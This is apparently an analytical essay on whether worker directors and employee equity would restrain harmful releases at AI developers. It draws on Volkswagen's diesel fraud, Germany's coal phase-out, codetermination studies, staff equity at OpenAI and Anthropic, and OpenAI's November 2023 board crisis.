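If worker directors approve a rushed release to save jobs, people outside the company may be harmed, and owners who also gain have no reason to object. Volkswagen's diesel fraud is the best-known test of worker directors in this situation, because they held half the seats on the company's supervisory board throughout.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

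From 2007 to 2015, Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The owners gained from the extra sales and the staff gained work, while people who lived near busy roads breathed the exhaust.

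Volkswagen's workers had more power than workers usually get from holding ten of 20 board seats. The Porsche and Piëch families held just over half of the shareholders' votes but only five seats. The state of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, held 20% of the votes and two seats. Its politicians wanted jobs in the region as much as the unions did. Together, the state's and workers' directors had 12 votes to eight, so the chair's casting vote could not help the other owners. Under a special law, building or moving a factory also requires a two-thirds majority of the board, so the worker directors could block it alone. According to openDemocracy, observers called the arrangement "co-management".

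The staff used this power in April 2015, when the board's chair, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The works council's leader, Bernd Osterloh, and the state's premier, Stephan Weil, both backed Winterkorn, as did some of Piëch's relatives. Piëch resigned instead. Berthold Huber, the union leader who also sat on Siemens's board, became acting chair of Volkswagen's supervisory board and still held that post when American regulators exposed the fraud on 18 September.

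### What the worker directors knew

Nobody has shown that any worker director knew about the fraud before then. Piëch reportedly told prosecutors that he had heard rumours of it in February 2015 (Space Daily, *Dieselgate fallout leads to score settling at Volkswagen*). He was said to have told four directors: Osterloh and Huber from the workers' side, and Weil and Wolfgang Porsche from the owners' side (McHugh, Associated Press). All four rejected the claim, and Volkswagen said an internal investigation had found no evidence for it. Huber said he could swear in any court that Piëch had not spoken to him about the matter (Fortune, 2017). Even on Piëch's account, the four heard about the cheating only in its last months, and the workers' side did no better or worse than the owners' side.

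The worker directors could have asked questions without a tip-off. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that some diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. They did not name the manufacturer, but California's regulator raised the matter with Volkswagen, which recalled about half a million cars in the United States that December. Any member of the supervisory board could have demanded a report on why so many cars needed new software. Managers might have lied, but lying to the board would have increased their legal risk.

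Some of Volkswagen's engineers knew about the emissions fraud because they had written the software for it. A worker director can tell the board about such a fraud only if staff report it, but these engineers had taken part and risked losing their jobs or facing criminal charges if they did. By early 2017, American prosecutors had charged seven former employees. Staff at an AI developer who had helped to rig a safety test would have the same reason to hide it, even from a director they had elected.

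### How the board responded

The supervisory board's executive committee, headed by Huber as acting chair, cleared Winterkorn five days after the exposure. In a statement that Volkswagen issued on 23 September, the committee said he "had no knowledge of the manipulation of emissions data" and thanked him for his "towering contributions". It could not have established in that time what he had known. Winterkorn resigned, and the committee said it expected more people to go. In a later Volkswagen statement, it also defended managers for not disclosing the problem sooner, on the grounds that their lawyers had led them to expect a settlement with the American authorities first.

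According to the German broadcaster DW, Piëch reportedly told prosecutors that Winterkorn had known of the cheating well before the public did, which Winterkorn denied. In 2021, after a long inquiry, the supervisory board concluded that Winterkorn had breached his duties by failing to investigate properly from July 2015 on. He agreed to pay the company €11.2 million but did not accept that he had done wrong.

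The fraud eventually hurt the staff as well. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States, and fines, repairs and compensation cost it more than €30 billion. In November 2016 it announced 30,000 job cuts, and the scandal was one of several reasons. The works council won a promise of no compulsory redundancies in Germany until 2025. If worker directors had foreseen all this, even those who cared only about their colleagues would have had good reason to stop the fraud. But the fraud stayed hidden for eight years, and during that time it could have looked like a safe source of jobs.

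### Was codetermination to blame?

Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015) argued in *The Bug at Volkswagen* that codetermination was one of three causes of the board's failure, along with family control and state ownership. They began by asking why oversight failed at a company with three very large owners. Shareholders with small stakes often fail to watch managers because it is not worth their trouble, but Volkswagen's large owners had every reason to watch.

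The first explanation is that a board with worker directors is partly supervising itself. Managers are supposed to catch employees who shirk or break rules, and the board is supposed to make sure managers do this. If employees hold half the seats, they may prefer gentler supervision. Owners then respond by settling important matters privately with managers, sending out board papers late and holding fewer meetings. This shuts out the worker directors, but it also leaves the whole board badly informed.

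*The Bug at Volkswagen* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) gives the second explanation, that everyone on the board wanted the company to grow. Piëch wanted to build the world's largest carmaker, even if that reduced profit. Growth also meant jobs, which pleased the unions and the state. Elson and his co-authors think a company obeys the law only if its board and managers distrust each other to some extent, and at Volkswagen nobody had a reason to ask how the growth came about.

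The first of these explanations depends on conflict between workers and owners, and the second depends on agreement between them. The second fits the facts better, because the engineers and managers who cheated at Volkswagen were serving the company's sales targets rather than shirking. But if agreement was the problem, the workers' side only failed to add a check that the owners' side had also failed to provide. A board with only Piëch's family, the state and Qatar's investment fund on it would have wanted growth too, though perhaps with less concern for German jobs.

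In reply, *Did the German stakeholder model fail in Wirecard and Volkswagen*, published by ECGI, a European network of corporate governance scholars, blames expansion at all costs, a hierarchical culture, and family and state ownership. A case elsewhere supports this reply by suggesting that companies can commit emissions fraud without codetermination. In 1998, seven makers of lorry engines settled American charges that they had used similar software to beat emissions tests. They included Caterpillar and Cummins, which had no worker directors.

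If executives hid the fraud from the entire board, the worker directors would be more fully excused, since they could not have stopped it. But that would also weaken the case for worker directors elsewhere. If managers can hide a fraud for eight years from ten worker directors with close ties to the workforce, they could probably hide a failed safety test from a single worker director.

### The coal phase-out

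Volkswagen's worker directors may not have known about the harm, but everyone at a coal company must know that burning coal warms the climate. RWE, Germany's largest power producer, digs lignite, a soft brown coal, from open pits west of Cologne and burns it in its own power stations. Worker representatives hold half the seats on its supervisory board. Frank Bsirske, who led the service workers' union Verdi and belonged to the Green Party, was the board's vice-chair for many years.

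In 2015 the economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, proposed a levy on Germany's oldest and dirtiest coal plants. RWE's managers opposed it, as did Verdi, under Bsirske, and the mining union IG BCE. The two unions brought thousands of coal workers to Berlin to protest. The government dropped the levy in July and instead paid the operators to put several lignite plants into reserve before closing them, with electricity customers bearing the cost. Bsirske's party wanted a quick end to coal, but in his union work he evidently gave more weight to his members' jobs.

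The unions did accept some closures. They had seats on the commission that recommended in January 2019 that Germany stop burning coal for power by 2038 at the latest, and they voted for the plan. A 2020 law gave older coal workers up to five years of income until they could draw a pension. It also provided for €2.6 billion in compensation to RWE, and a companion law set aside billions for the coal regions. In 2022, RWE agreed with the government to bring forward its exit from lignite power to 2030.

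About 20,000 people worked in German lignite at the time of the commission, many in places with few other jobs that paid as well. A miner whose pit closed without compensation would have lost much of his income, while his share of the climate benefit would have been too small to notice. The unions therefore sought time, money and replacement jobs. They call this a "just transition", an idea that Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2020), the German unions' research foundation, traces mainly to North American unions in the 1990s.

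The hard coal industry, where worker directors had full parity, had followed a similar course. In 2007 IG BCE accepted an end to subsidised mining by 2018 in return for a promise of no compulsory redundancies, though the mines were closed because of their cost, not the climate.

It is hard to tell how much the board seats contributed to any of this, because board deliberations are secret and the unions could also press the government through the Social Democrats. RWE's owners, including many town councils that relied on its dividends, had their own reasons to want coal to last. Still, worker directors probably did not push RWE to leave coal sooner than its owners wished.

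An AI developer could try the same bargain by guaranteeing jobs and pay while a safety problem delays a release. Worker directors would then have less reason to approve an untested model just to avoid layoffs.

### Social responsibility and emissions

The statistical evidence is more favorable to worker directors. Scholz and Vitols (2019), in *Board-level codetermination*, compared the strength of codetermination at 96 German companies between 2006 and 2014 with the companies' policies on social responsibility. They scored each company from 0 to 100 on an index that includes the make-up of its supervisory board and the board's committees.

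Scholz and Vitols separated substantive policies, which should change what a company does, from symbolic ones, which mainly improve its image. The substantive policies were specific targets for cutting emissions, separate sustainability reports and job guarantees. The symbolic ones included executives' public statements and membership of the UN Global Compact, which commits a company to little. Companies with stronger codetermination had more of the substantive policies, after allowing for sales, profitability, ownership and industry, but not significantly more of the symbolic ones. Scholz and Vitols's explanation is that staff benefit directly from secure jobs and a cleaner workplace but gain little from a better image, according to the summary in Böckler Impuls, *Mitbestimmung fördert CSR* (2019).

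In *Employee Participation in Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility*, the legal scholar Gelter (2016) distinguishes a company's "internal" responsibility to its own staff from its "external" responsibility to everyone else. Job guarantees are internal, and worker directors unsurprisingly favour them. Emissions targets are a better sign of concern for outsiders, but a company can set a target and fail to meet it.

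Scholz (2023), in *Unternehmensmitbestimmung und die sozialökologische Transformation*, used a broader measure, the data company Refinitiv's ratings of 224 listed German companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Of the 89 companies with parity, 36 were in the highest rating group, compared with seven of the 95 with no worker directors. Much of this gap reflects company size, because large companies have more staff to write the reports on which the ratings depend.

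After allowing for market value, industry and how widely investors held the shares, Scholz found that a company with the strongest codetermination rated 18.9 points higher out of 100 than one with none. The true difference may well be smaller because this estimate uses market value in plain euros, which Scholz explains lets a few giant companies distort the result. He also ran a version that reduces their influence. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores he published implies a difference of about 11 points in that version.

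Codetermination was also associated with better ratings for emissions, human rights and product responsibility, the category closest to the safety of an AI model. But Refinitiv relies on what companies publish and marks them down for what they leave out, so worker directors who insisted on fuller reports could raise a company's rating without preventing any pollution. Refinitiv also compares companies within the same industry, so a coal company can rate well by polluting less than its rivals. Like the study with Vitols, this one shows only a correlation. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, which campaigns for codetermination, supported both studies, though that does not make the results wrong.

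Scholz acknowledges that environmental aims and jobs can clash badly in the energy and car industries. He still expects worker directors there to support the change or at least soften it. His model allows average ratings to differ between industries, but he does not test whether codetermination has a weaker effect where jobs depend on pollution. That comparison would be the most useful one for applying his results to AI.

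Böckler Impuls (2019) describes a study of carbon emissions in Australia by Raymond Markey and colleagues. It covered staff influence in the workplace, from team discussions to elected representatives, but not on the board. Efforts to protect the environment were greatest where several of these forms of influence existed together and where joint committees of staff and managers had an explicit duty to deal with environmental questions. An AI developer that wanted its staff to raise dangers to the public might likewise do better to give a staff committee that task in writing than to hope that a worker director will take it on.

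### Tax and honest accounts

A company that avoids tax leaves other taxpayers to make up the difference, while the money it saves can go to shareholders or staff. Gleason, Kieback and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring or payroll maximization?*, studied this at 203 listed German companies between 2009 and 2015. They compared companies above and below 500 domestic employees, the threshold at which workers get a third of the board seats, and excluded those with 1,000 or more.

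Gleason and colleagues called a company aggressive if it paid a lower tax rate than others of similar size in its industry. On average, worker directors made no clear difference to the tax rate. An average can hide opposite effects in cautious and aggressive companies, so they also estimated the difference separately for each group. Among the most aggressive companies, those with worker directors paid a tax rate six to seven percentage points higher. If similar companies paid 30% and an aggressive one paid 10%, a seven-point difference would raise its rate to 17%.

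Among the companies most cautious about tax, those with worker directors had tax rates about eight points lower. Worker directors seem to have steered companies away from both extremes of tax planning. Any careful director might do the same for shareholders, so the pattern need not reflect concern for the public.

The pattern changed when jobs were at stake. Tax planning can involve moving work to a country with lower taxes, which is easier for companies with many foreign sales. At those companies, worker directors were still associated with less aggressive planning where planning was most aggressive, but no longer with lower taxes where it was least aggressive. At financially weak companies with few foreign sales, worker directors did not restrain even the most aggressive planning. Staff there may have accepted tax avoidance because it helped keep their employer in business.

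Gleason and colleagues found a similar split in how companies reported their profits. A manufacturer can raise its reported profit by producing more than it can sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of 100 and sells 100 units. If it makes 100 units, each carries a fixed cost of 1. If it makes 200, each carries 0.5, and reported profit rises by 50 even though the extra units are unsold. This misleads lenders and investors, but it gives the staff more work.

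| Practice | What it means for staff | Difference at companies with worker directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producing more than the industry norm | More work | More of it, by about 10% of assets on average |
| Deep cuts to administrative spending to raise profit | Lower pay or fewer jobs | Smaller cuts, by about 5% of assets |
| Unusual accounting entries that raise or lower profit | Little direct effect | Less extreme in both directions |

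Companies just above the threshold may differ from those just below it in other ways. For example, companies with worker directors spent less on research. Gleason and colleagues adjusted for this in the tax comparison and mostly found no effect at false thresholds between 600 and 1,400 employees, but they still advise caution. The figure for overproduction is also based on only 235 yearly observations of manufacturers.

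### When staff restrain a harm

One rule would explain most of these findings: staff restrain a harm if they suffer from it, learn of it or are ashamed of it, and are less likely to if their jobs depend on the harm. It fits the overproduction and the coal protests well. It also fits Volkswagen, where few people knew of the fraud and growth brought jobs.

Knowledge appears to be the weakest of the three motives on its own. Coal workers knew about climate change and Volkswagen's engineers knew about their software, yet neither group stopped the harm. This is a problem for Ferreras's argument for a staff veto, which rests largely on what staff know.

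The evidence for shame is indirect. Gleason and colleagues cite research in which employees reacted badly to news that their company avoided tax. That reaction might explain why worker directors restrained aggressive tax planning even where such planning threatened few jobs. But shame cannot explain why cautious companies with worker directors paid less tax.

Scholz's emissions ratings are the hardest result to reconcile with the rule, because a company's staff suffer no more from its carbon emissions than anyone else does. Perhaps most companies can cut emissions without losing jobs, in which case even mild concern among staff would be enough for them to support cuts. The higher ratings might also reflect better reporting. If the rule is right, the link between codetermination and emissions should be weaker or absent at companies whose business depends on burning fuel.

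The rule gives different predictions for different dangers from AI. If a model helps criminals defraud pensioners or break into hospitals' computers, the developer's staff will mostly escape the damage while their company earns the revenue, which would put them in much the same position as Volkswagen's workers. A disaster that could kill people everywhere would threaten the staff and their families too, which gives them a reason for caution that the coal miners lacked. But that reason matters only to staff who think the disaster is likely and that their own company's restraint would help prevent it.

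## How shares and options change what staff want

Staff who fear a worldwide disaster have a reason to slow their company, but most of them also own part of it and could lose money if it delays a launch. Whether this makes them reckless depends on how much they own and how much they think a delay would reduce the danger.

### How AI developers pay in equity

Much of the pay at a frontier AI developer comes as equity, meaning shares, options to buy shares at a fixed price, or similar claims on the company's value. One such claim is the restricted stock unit, a promise of a free share once the employee has met conditions, usually a period of service. Equity "vests" when the employee meets its conditions. Under a common American schedule, a quarter of a grant vests after a year and the rest in small instalments over the next three years. Employees who leave early lose the unvested part.

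Developers have loosened vesting terms to attract researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new staff must work for six months before any equity vests. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules as a further perk.

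Shares in a private company are hard to sell even after they vest. Employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, a sale in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. The company decides when the sale happens, who may sell and how much. After a public listing, employees can sell on the stock exchange, but they normally face a lock-up first, a period in which they may sell little or nothing.

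### What staff own at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which is still private, completed a tender offer in August 2026 in which current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. This was its third large sale, after sales of about $1.5 billion and $6.6 billion, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average equity pay for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

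Anthropic's staff own far more, at least on paper. Its listing price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Staff then held options on about 1.77 billion shares and stock units for another 1.03 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values these holdings at $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Staff would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, at an average of $2.91 a share, and would also owe tax.

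Most employees own much less than the average. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that 600 early employees each hold more than $100 million and up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million. If these estimates are right, an employee in the middle of the range has about $10 million.

*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives a much higher total of $430 billion, probably because it includes the seven founders, who own about 240 million shares each. Their shares and the staff's, valued at the first day's closing price of $97.17, come to almost exactly $430 billion after subtracting the cost of exercising the options.

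Staff can't yet sell most of their equity. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% becomes eligible after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists further possible dates for restricted shares, from 27 to 76 days after the prospectus, which means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. For now, at least nine tenths of the staff's equity depends on the share price.

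Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would be worth about $111 billion in total at the listing price. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match these gifts. Lichtenberg adds that Anthropic has put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund.

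### OpenAI's terms for departing staff

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, did not sign. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

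OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise. In June it agreed to let former employees sell in tender offers on the same terms as current ones. Before that, the company could have left a critic with shares valuable on paper but very hard to sell.

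The dispute supports Ferreras's point that money can buy the silence of people who leave. OpenAI's reversal protected only vested equity, and employees who resign in protest normally still lose their unvested equity. At Anthropic, none of the stock units in EconoTimes' calculation had vested when the company listed. They were worth about $85 billion at the listing price, or an average of $16 million per employee.

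### A vote to delay a release

Suppose an AI developer's employees vote on whether to delay a new model for more testing. Let *E* be the value of an employee's equity and *d* the fraction of it that a delay would cost. Let *p* be the amount by which a delay would reduce the chance of a disaster. In that disaster, the employee's equity would become worthless and they would suffer other losses worth *J*. Finally, let *H* be the money value they put on sparing other people. The employee favours delay if

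*p*(*E* + *J* + *H*) > *dE*

The left side is the average loss that the delay prevents, and the right side is what it costs the employee.

Suppose an employee has *E* = $5 million and *J* = $1 million, with *d* = 3% and *p* = 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative, though 3% is roughly what a one-month setback would cost a company whose value grows by 40% a year. The delay costs the employee $150,000 (3% of $5 million) and saves them $30,000 on average (0.5% of $6 million). Concern for others has to make up the remaining $120,000, so *H* must exceed $120,000 ÷ 0.005, or $24 million.

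This employee is voting on whether to give up $120,000, or 2.4% of their equity, to cut the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. Many people who took the danger seriously would probably agree to that, even though few would spend $24 million on strangers.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest *H* at which an employee favours delay:

*H* > (*d*/*p* − 1)*E* − *J*

The table keeps *d* at 3% and *J* at $1 million and varies the other two numbers. "None" means self-interest alone would lead the employee to favour delay or, at worst, be indifferent.

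| Employee's equity (*E*) | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.2 million | $4.8 million | None | None | None |
| $1 million | $28 million | $4 million | $1 million | None |
| $5 million | $144 million | $24 million | $9 million | None |
| $10 million | $289 million | $49 million | $19 million | None |
| $44 million | $1,275 million | $219 million | $87 million | None |

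Equity makes an employee less willing to wait if *d* is larger than *p*, and more willing if *p* is larger than *d*. When both are 3%, equity makes no difference. If a delay cut the chance of disaster by five percentage points, an employee with $44 million would have a much stronger selfish reason to wait than one with $1 million. But few employees are likely to think that delaying a single release would reduce the danger that much, so in most votes equity would make them more inclined to release the model.

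### What the formula leaves out

A *J* of $1 million covers little more than lost pay and leaves out the risk to the employee's own life. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million. If *J* is set at that value, the required *H* falls from $24 million to $12 million. An employee who also valued a partner's life at $13 million would favour delay even without caring about strangers.

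But the company would survive many disasters. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in the days after regulators exposed its emissions fraud. If a disaster would cost an AI developer a third of its value, only a third of *E* belongs on the left side of the formula. The required *H* then rises to about $27 million, and equity favours caution only if *p* is above 9%. If the model harmed outsiders without affecting the share price, *H* would have to exceed $29 million and equity would never favour caution.

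Competition also makes delay less attractive. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model in the meantime, waiting prevents little harm and may cost a lot. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. An employee who believes this might put *d* far above 3%. But EconoTimes reported that, according to the same prospectus, safeguards against model theft had delayed Anthropic's frontier training by more than a month. Investors still paid record sums for its shares, so a short delay may cost less than staff fear.

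A rule that makes all developers wait hurts each of them less than waiting alone would, and prevents more harm, because no rival can overtake them. This could explain why, as Curi reports, some of the industry's best-paid researchers have pressed their employers to accept regulation. The same people might well vote against a delay that applied only to their own company.

The formula also counts every dollar equally, which probably exaggerates the effect of great wealth. An employee with $44 million would lose $1.3 million from the delay but might miss it less than a colleague with $200,000 would miss $6,000. Very rich employees also have enough money to follow their conscience, and the best researchers could easily find another job. The large sums in the bottom row of the table therefore do not show that Anthropic's richest employees would be its most reckless.

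Pledges to charity reduce the effect of equity if donors care less about the money they will give away than the money they will keep. Suppose the employee with $5 million has pledged 80% of it. If they don't care how much the charity receives, only the remaining $1 million counts as *E*, and the required *H* falls from $24 million to $4 million. If they value a donated dollar as much as one of their own, *H* stays at $24 million. Donors who plan to save lives with the money may be especially reluctant to see the share price fall.

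### Why options reward risk more than shares do

Staff options create the same temptation to take risks as executives' options do. Suppose a share trades at $100 and will stay there if the company waits. If the company rushes a launch, the price is equally likely to go to $160 or $20. That averages $90, so a shareholder who looked only at the average would prefer to wait.

An employee with an option to buy at $100 gains nothing if the company waits. If the company rushes the launch and it succeeds, the option is worth $60. If the launch fails, the employee does not use the option. The rushed launch is worth $30 on average to this employee, even though it makes the company less valuable.

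Options reward risk more than shares do, especially when the exercise price, which the employee pays for the share, is close to the current share price. Anthropic's staff options let holders buy an $83 share for $2.91 on average. If the share price halved, the average option would lose 52% of its value, compared with 50% for a share. Anthropic's older options therefore reward risk only slightly more than shares do. Stock units have no exercise price, so they work like shares once they vest.

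Recent recruits may have less favourable options. If an employee can buy the $83 share for $41.50, the option is worth $41.50 when exercised. A delay that cuts the share price by 3%, or $2.49, cuts the option's value by 6%. In the illustrative vote, an employee with $5 million of these options would favour delay only if *H* exceeded $54 million, compared with $24 million for a colleague with $5 million of shares.

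### What studies of employee ownership found

*When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck, 2006) studied listed companies in which employees held a substantial block of votes through their shares. These companies took fewer risks, invested less in long-term assets and grew more slowly than other companies. The paper's explanation is that employees vote to protect their wages and jobs as well as the value of their shares.

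This fits the formula if *J* is large compared with *E*. An ordinary employee with a small stake in the company is hurt more by losing the job than by a fall in the share price. At Anthropic the reverse is usually true, so the study is better evidence of how AI company staff might vote if they owned little equity. It also shows only a correlation. Managers have sometimes given employees shares to fend off a takeover, and companies whose managers are safe from takeovers may grow slowly for that reason alone.

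*Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk* (Bova, Kolev, Thomas and Zhang, 2015) similarly found that companies tended to take less risk when their ordinary employees owned more of their stock. A likely reason is that these employees depend on one company for both their pay and much of their savings, and want to protect them. The finding supports including *E* on the left side of the formula. But like the German studies of worker directors, the paper did not measure harm to outsiders.

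The least reassuring evidence comes from accounting fraud. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal examined companies accused of misstating their accounts. While misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees more options than similar companies did, and more than they granted in other years. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower.

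Managers may have used the options to buy silence, or employees who expected to get rich may have persuaded themselves that nothing was wrong. Companies that exaggerate their success may also grant more options because they are trying to grow fast, but that would not explain why fewer employees spoke up. If equity keeps people quiet, it weakens the case for worker directors in a way that the voting formula does not capture, because the colleague who would have to tell a worker director about a failed safety test may have $10 million at stake.

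Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's promise shows that people do not always act as the formula predicts. Suppose he thought that his freedom to speak would cut the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. Giving up $1.7 million would then make sense only if *J* and *H* together exceeded $340 million. He may have valued other people's safety that highly, or he may simply have been unwilling to sign away his right to criticise. Other departing employees did sign, so one determined person's refusal does not show what most staff would do.

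### Removing the worker director's financial stake

Money may influence a worker director more than it influences the staff who elect them. One vote among 5,000 almost never decides the result, so voting for caution costs an employee practically nothing. A director on a small board may well cast the deciding vote on a release, and could lose a great deal of money by opposing it.

A developer could bar its worker directors from owning equity, as Anthropic does with the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *E* would then be zero, and so would the right side of the formula. But few employees would give up $10 million in equity for a board seat. The candidates might mostly be newcomers with little equity to give up or people who feel very strongly about safety, and neither group would be typical of the staff.

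Selling equity before taking office would cost a director less. The company could buy the director's shares at the market price, and the director could put the money into a fund that invests in hundreds of companies. The sale should come before the first board meeting, because a director who learned of an alarming test result could not lawfully sell until the public knew about it. At a private developer, the director would need a tender offer or a special purchase by the company. Unvested equity is harder to handle. The company could let it vest early or pay cash for it. It would also have to rule out new grants for some years after the director left the board, because the director might otherwise try to please the managers who award them.

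Deferred pay would let directors keep their equity but stop them from selling it for several years after a release. They could not sell at a profit before the model's dangers became known, and they would have no reason to rush a model out just before a tender offer, like the one pending at OpenAI in November 2023. The company could also hold back a cash bonus and cancel it if the model caused serious harm. Since the financial crisis, European law has required banks to defer part of senior staff's bonuses, for similar reasons.

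For a director with the same illustrative figures as before, the remedies compare as follows:

| What the director owns | *H* needed to favour delay |
| --- | --- |
| $5 million in shares, which they can sell before any disaster | $29 million |
| $5 million in shares, which they cannot sell for years | $24 million |
| The same, plus a $2 million bonus lost in a disaster | $22 million |
| No shares in the company, after selling them for $5 million | None |

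Deferred pay has a modest effect because the director loses the money only if a disaster happens, and delaying a release changes the chance of that by half a percentage point. Selling the shares works better because the director then no longer loses money every time a release slips. Deferring pay also gives the company more power over its critics, as OpenAI's old terms did, unless the contract says that staff keep their deferred pay when they resign or speak out.

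A director without shares could be too cautious. Delaying a model might deprive patients of a useful medical tool or leave a security flaw unrepaired, and such a director would lose nothing by it. The formula can account for the harm of waiting by subtracting it from *H*, but the director would have to care about that harm too. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called Anthropic's reliance on its disinterested trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on worker directors without a financial stake would be the same kind of gamble.

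None of these remedies changes what the voters own. Anthropic's staff vote through their Class E shares, so an employee with $100 million in other shares gets no extra influence in those votes. But most of the voters still have a fortune in Anthropic equity, and they could elect a director who owns no shares but has promised them faster releases.

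## What OpenAI's staff did in November 2023

OpenAI's employees had no vote on its board in November 2023, but they forced it to reverse its most important decision within four days. Many of them were waiting to sell shares at the time. Elon Musk's later lawsuit against the company made public many messages from those days and sworn testimony from several of the main participants.

### From dismissal to return

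The charity that controlled OpenAI had a board of six. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three, who owned no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

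At noon in California on Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors told Altman that they had dismissed him. OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal immediately and gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board also removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Murati had learned of the decision the night before. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of it 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. By that night Brockman, the head of research and a few other researchers had resigned.

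On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. OpenAI's executives pressed the board to take him back, but on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that the company was ready to hire Altman and his team.

The staff letter appeared on Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces it in full. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for all OpenAI employees. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and Altman and Brockman returned to their positions.

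DatacenterDynamics first counted 505 signers and later 721. By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The remaining directors were still willing to test whether staff would leave. Investors were exploring a lawsuit.

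On Tuesday the two sides negotiated over a new board. Microsoft had no seat, but Altman texted its executives to ask whether they could accept particular candidates, and they rejected some. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a board of three: Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. Staff did not get everything they had asked for, because D'Angelo stayed, Hurd did not join, and Altman did not get a board seat until March 2024. Taylor (2023), the new chair, wrote at the end of November that the board would focus on stabilising the company, finding more directors and improving governance.

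### The board's reasons

The public learned most of the board's reasons only later. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). At the trial in 2026, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

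Much of the written evidence came from Sutskever. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

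A serious weakness of the memo was that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. Asked why he had not spoken to the employees named in the memo, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." For example, the memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about a colleague's view on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed approval from the body that reviewed risks before release. Sutskever never asked that colleague, and in 2025 he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

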